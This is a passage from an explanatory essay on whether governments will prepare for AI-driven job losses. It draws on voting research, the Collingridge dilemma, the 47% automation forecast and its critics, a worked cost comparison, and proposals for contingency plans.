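Some affected workers may not be counted as unemployed. Palagashvili found that solo self-employment had risen disproportionately in AI-exposed occupations since early 2024. She does not claim that AI caused this, and many of these people may have chosen to work for themselves. But a designer who loses her job and takes occasional freelance work might never appear in a layoff notice or the unemployment rate. If she then lost her freelance work, ordinary unemployment insurance would usually pay her nothing. The pandemic programme that covered self-employed workers ended in 2021.

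## Why governments tend to act late, and whether AI is different

Congress had many warnings about AI and jobs but had done little to prepare. Research on natural disasters suggests one reason. Voters reward politicians for helping people after a disaster, but apparently not for preparing for one.

### What voters reward

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with the vote in more than 3,100 American counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It compared each county with itself across elections and adjusted for national swings, so lasting differences between counties could not explain the results. It counted relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, separately from preparedness, such as flood defences.

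When disaster relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no measurable effect on votes, even for projects that began and ended within one presidential term. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

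The $15 is an average over past projects, and the next project might be worth less. But it could be worth far less and still be a good use of money.

Voters also responded only to relief that went directly to individuals, not to spending on things like clearing debris. In a wave of layoffs, they would probably reward weekly benefit payments but not earlier spending on a new computer system for the unemployment office. The Labor Department probably lost the administration few votes when it cancelled grants for such systems in 2025.

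*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) argues that voters do care about prevention. In its national surveys, large majorities wanted more spending on prevention, even if that meant higher taxes or less relief. Ballot measures on disaster prevention also passed as often as other measures. *Ready When the Big One Comes?* (Bechtel and Mannino, 2021) found that support for preparedness rose when people learned how well it worked and how little it cost.

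These findings are compatible with the election results, because a voter can favour flood defences and never learn that the president paid for them. Gilens and colleagues also cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than about preparation. If voters fail to reward preparation because they don't hear about it, politicians could win some credit by publicising it, though a flood will still get more news coverage than a dam that holds.

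### Why displaced workers have little influence

People who lose their jobs in the United States seem less likely to vote afterwards, though they could in principle organise and demand help. Hernandez Martinez, Krolikowski and McCallum (2026), in *From Pink Slips to Polling Stations*, collected about 85,000 official layoff notices and compared counties that had large layoffs with similar counties in the same state. Turnout fell by 0.14 percentage points after a large layoff announcement, and incumbents did not clearly do worse. Public payments to residents rose, but apparently only because existing programmes paid out automatically.

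The cause of job losses also affects whether people vote. Chugunova, Keller and Samila (2023), in *Structural Shocks and Political Participation in the US*, compared areas exposed to industrial robots with areas exposed to Chinese imports between 2000 and 2016. Household incomes fell by similar amounts in both. Robots reduced turnout at presidential elections by about a million votes over a typical eight-year period, while imports did not reduce it. In a survey experiment, people thought that layoffs from automation were more inevitable than layoffs from imports, and that the federal government was less able to deal with them. This may explain the lower turnout, since people who believe that no government can help have little reason to vote.

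Unions might persuade such people otherwise, but union membership rates fell in regions more exposed to robots, according to *Robots Replacing Trade Unions* (2025), a study of 15 western European countries. *Engaged robots, disengaged workers* (Gonzalez‐Rostani, 2024) finds that workers exposed to technological change are also less likely to feel close to any political party.

Losing a job may discourage people from voting most when few others around them are out of work. According to the University of Oxford's *Previous unemployment influences voter turnout says Oxford study*, past job loss makes people 9% less likely to vote, but the effect is 13% where unemployment is low and 6% where it is high. An accountant who loses her job to AI may therefore be less likely to vote if most of her neighbours are still working.

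Losing a job does not always make people withdraw from politics. *Job Loss and Political Entry* (Barros and Schmeißer, 2024) found that Brazilian workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs became more likely to join a party and run for local office.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Even a government with every incentive to prepare may not know what to prepare for. In 1980 the British academic David Collingridge argued that society can steer a technology most easily while it is new, when nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, "control has become costly and slow", as he put it in a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Firms that have invested in the technology and customers who depend on it will resist new rules.

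Collingridge's remedies included keeping several options open and preferring decisions that are easy to correct. A government that followed this advice might, for example, limit how quickly insurers automate claims and review the limit every year. It would not ban this automation permanently, and it would keep enough of its own staff to process benefits without AI.

Regulation since 1980 has worked better than the dilemma implies. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, examines about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and concludes that rules often start late and then catch up. Governments made manufacturers clean up car exhaust only after millions of dirty cars were on the road, but cars did become much cleaner. Regulators did best where they understood how the harm occurred, even if the technology was new. They struggled with technologies that have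 broad, loosely defined uses, and with risks that depend heavily on how people respond. AI's effect on employment involves both.

A late response is also good enough only if the harm can still be reversed. Air quality can recover fairly quickly when emissions fall, but a graduate who spends six years outside the profession she trained for may never enter it.

The dilemma is a much stronger argument against early rules on AI itself than against early help for workers. Officials writing a rule on automated insurance claims need to know what the software can do and how firms will use it, but they don't need to know either to replace part of someone's lost wages.

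### The forecast that 47% of jobs were at risk

The best-known forecast in this field is a good example of why governments might reasonably wait. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk from computers. They reached the figure in four steps:

1. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as fully automatable or not.
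2. They described each occupation by nine characteristics that they thought made automation harder, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion.
3. An algorithm learned how the characteristics related to the labels, and used this to give each of 702 occupations a probability of automation.
4. They added up employment in the occupations with a probability above 70%.

The estimate travelled widely. According to the New Statesman, Barack Obama's economic advisers and the Bank of England both adopted the method.

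In 2016 the economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn put the American figure at only 9%. They used a survey of what individual people do at work, because two people with the same job title may do different tasks. One bookkeeper may spend all day entering invoices, while another spends half of it with clients.

Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, replied that this method also used workers' sex, education and income, so it would rate a female taxi driver with a PhD as safer from self-driving cars than a man who had driven for decades. This criticism is good, but the 9% study relied on the same 70 labels as the original, so neither number can be used to confirm the labels.

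Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, thought the labels were the main weakness. The researchers had labelled accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although these jobs include interviewing staff and interpreting records. Coelli and Borland also tested the probabilities against changes in American employment from 2013 to 2018. Once they allowed for the usual distinction between routine and non-routine work, the probabilities did not help explain those changes.

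Mass job losses did not follow in the next decade. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* found that employment had grown in all 21 countries it studied. It grew by 6% in high-risk jobs and 18% in low-risk ones. In the United States, total employment rose by 13% between 2014 and 2024, to 170 million (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). An earlier Bureau article found little sign of a general acceleration in job losses in the occupations that writers on automation often cite as doomed.

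Osborne and Frey say their 2013 study "wasn't even a prediction", only an estimate of what technology could do. The study does say that it makes no attempt to forecast how many jobs will go. But it also suggests a period of "perhaps a decade or two" and calls high-risk occupations "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon", so readers had some reason to take it for a forecast. The estimate could still look more accurate by 2033, two decades after the study, particularly for accountants.

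A government that had acted fully on the forecast in 2013 would have wasted a great deal of money. Retraining all of the roughly 65 million Americans in high-risk occupations at $27,000 each, the average cost per participant in trade assistance, would have cost nearly $1.8 trillion. Much of the training might also have been for the wrong jobs, because the forecast treated originality and artistic knowledge as protection against machines, and AI can now write and draw.

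### When early action costs less than waiting

Waiting is useful because it lets a government learn whether the forecast is right before paying for the response. But if the forecast is right, waiting means that help starts later. A small example with invented figures shows how the benefit of waiting compares with the harm from delay.

Suppose mass displacement would cause $100 billion of harm if the government did nothing. A full programme costs $30 billion. It prevents $50 billion of the harm if it is ready when the job losses begin, but only $40 billion if officials start designing it then. Designing it in advance costs $1 billion. The table gives the expected total cost, including the remaining harm, for three estimates of how likely the forecast is to be right.

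| Chance the forecast is right | Launch the full programme now | Design it now, launch only if needed | Wait, then design and launch if needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $32.5bn | $5bn | $4.5bn |
| 20% | $40bn | $17bn | $18bn |
| 80% | $70bn | $65bn | $72bn |

At 20%, for instance, designing the programme now costs 1 + 0.2 × (30 + 50) = $17 billion, while waiting costs 0.2 × (30 + 60) = $18 billion.

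Designing the programme early costs $1 billion and saves $10 billion if the forecast is right, so it is cheaper than waiting whenever the chance of that is above 10%. Launching the whole programme early is cheaper than waiting only if the chance is above 75%. People who argue about whether to "act now" on AI often have different actions in mind, and evidence that justifies a design team may be far too weak to justify a $30 billion programme.

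The example assumes that the government notices the job losses as soon as they begin. It might not, given how long economists have disagreed about young workers. A finished plan would then sit unused while people lost their jobs, unless it had a trigger that did not require agreement about the cause.

### Why AI might go better

The workers most exposed to AI have more political resources than the handloom weavers had. Many are graduates, who vote at higher rates than other people, and lawyers and doctors have powerful professional bodies. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won contractual limits on how studios could use AI, without any new law.

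But most people with these advantages already have established careers, while the strongest evidence of harm concerns people trying to start one. A 23-year-old who never got a job at a law firm has no colleagues to organise with. The Claude users in Anthropic's survey seemed more worried about junior colleagues' jobs than about their own, but they may not campaign for new benefits for them.

Public concern about AI taking jobs is high and not new. In a November 2023 survey of 6,000 Americans and Canadians, presented in Vandenbroeck's *The Coming AI Backlash*, people worried more about losing jobs to AI than about any other AI risk, including military uses. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in August 2025, 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently.

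Public concern about AI might not lead to useful laws. Retraining was the most popular response in the 2023 survey, with average support of 4 out of 5, but Republicans most favored immigration restrictions, which would not help a bookkeeper replaced by software. Restrictions are still tempting for a government that wants to appear active, because it can impose them faster than it can build a training system.

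The most important reason for optimism is that adoption may be slow. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that what AI can do and how quickly organisations change are separate matters. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked to suit electric motors. Hospitals and banks also have to deal with regulators, legal liability and old records before they can hand work over to AI. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, even a slow legislature may have time to respond.

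The adoption figures for 2026 partly support them. According to Federal Reserve estimates, Americans still use AI in only about one work hour in twenty, and there is no sign of a rapid rise. But this measure could miss the kind of use that matters most for jobs. If a programmer gives an AI agent a task and goes to lunch, the agent's work takes up almost none of her hours. Meanwhile, AI companies' revenue has grown very quickly.

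Both could be true if most firms are adopting AI slowly while a few occupations, such as programming, change very quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would then hold for the economy as a whole but not for programming. An AI agent that works with a firm's existing software also requires much less rebuilding than an electric motor did, so forty years is probably too long an estimate for AI adoption.

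### Why AI might go worse

AI's abilities can change while a bill is still in committee. In 2019, Coelli and Borland could reasonably describe interpreting a company's records as work AI was unlikely to take over. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public three years later. A law that lists the occupations eligible for help could be out of date before anyone receives a payment. Laws that provide help when workers lose earnings or employment falls would stay useful longer, because they don't require Congress to predict what AI will do next.

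AI could also affect many occupations at once. In the OECD's study, less-educated workers became more concentrated in high-risk jobs, yet their employment rate did not fall relative to other groups. The main reason was that the number of less-educated workers shrank in line with demand, as older workers retired and more young people stayed in education. Economies can adjust in this way over a generation without much help from governments, but not in five years. Retraining would also be harder, since becoming a bookkeeper won't help a paralegal if AI is taking over both jobs.

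AI could seriously reduce tax revenue, though people sometimes exaggerate the effect. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes provide more than four fifths of American federal revenue. Suppose a firm replaces an employee on $60,000 with $2,000 of AI services. The government loses $9,180 in payroll taxes and about $5,000 in income tax, or roughly $14,200. The firm saves $62,590, including its own share of the payroll tax. If all of those savings were taxed as profit at 21%, the government would get back about $13,100.

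The tax loss from one job could therefore be small. But if competition forces the firm to cut its prices, customers get most of the saving and the government recovers much less. The firm might also report its profits abroad. Even if the total loss is small, the money moves from payroll taxes, which pay for Social Security and unemployment benefits, to general revenue, and Congress would have to vote to move it back.

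On balance, slow adoption would help more than anything a government is likely to do, but it is also the most uncertain part of the optimistic case. The political prospects for government action look only slightly better than they were for factory workers, because the people AI has probably harmed so far are young and scattered.

### Contingency plans

A contingency plan sets out in advance what a government will do in several possible futures. In *AI is coming. Prepare for the worst*, Wiltshire and Chang urge Australia to make one for AI. They think mass unemployment is unlikely but worth planning for. Their options include a higher, time-limited unemployment benefit, earlier access to pension savings, faster retraining courses and a shorter working week.

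A better benefit would spread the cost of job losses across taxpayers. Early access to pension savings would make displaced workers pay for their own support and leave them poorer in old age, but an unprepared government might well choose it because it is easy to introduce quickly.

Germany could protect jobs quickly in the pandemic because it had long had a short-time work scheme. When business collapses, employers cut hours instead of jobs, and the state replaces part of the lost pay. In March 2020 the government only had to loosen the scheme's rules, and by April about six million workers were on it. The scheme suits temporary shocks but would do little for people whose work is not coming back.

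No government appears to have published a comparable plan for AI that links scenarios to agreed and funded measures. Britain has official scenarios for 2030 but no agreed measures. Sweden and Singapore have programmes, but they did not design them for mass displacement. Anthropic's three tiers link measures to levels of unemployment, but a company cannot commit public money to them.

Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* predicts uneven effects and favors targeted, adaptive policies over sweeping ones. A government could make a contingency plan of this kind without having to ask employers whether AI was to blame for job losses. For example, it could commit now to paying for 5,000 work placements for people trying to enter an occupation if the number of people under 30 working in it falls by 10% in a year. Officials could test the payment system with a few hundred people first. The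 government would sometimes pay for placements after an ordinary downturn, but that mistake would be fairly cheap.

Legislators also have a political reason to settle such measures early. Vandenbroeck points out that the people who gain from a new technology have most reason to promise compensation before it spreads, when they still need public support. Once it is in place, they can ignore the people who lost out. AI companies in 2026 still wanted public approval and were proposing safety nets themselves, so legislators had some bargaining power that they might not keep. A funded law would be harder to abandon than a promise, although Congress did eventually let trade assistance lapse.
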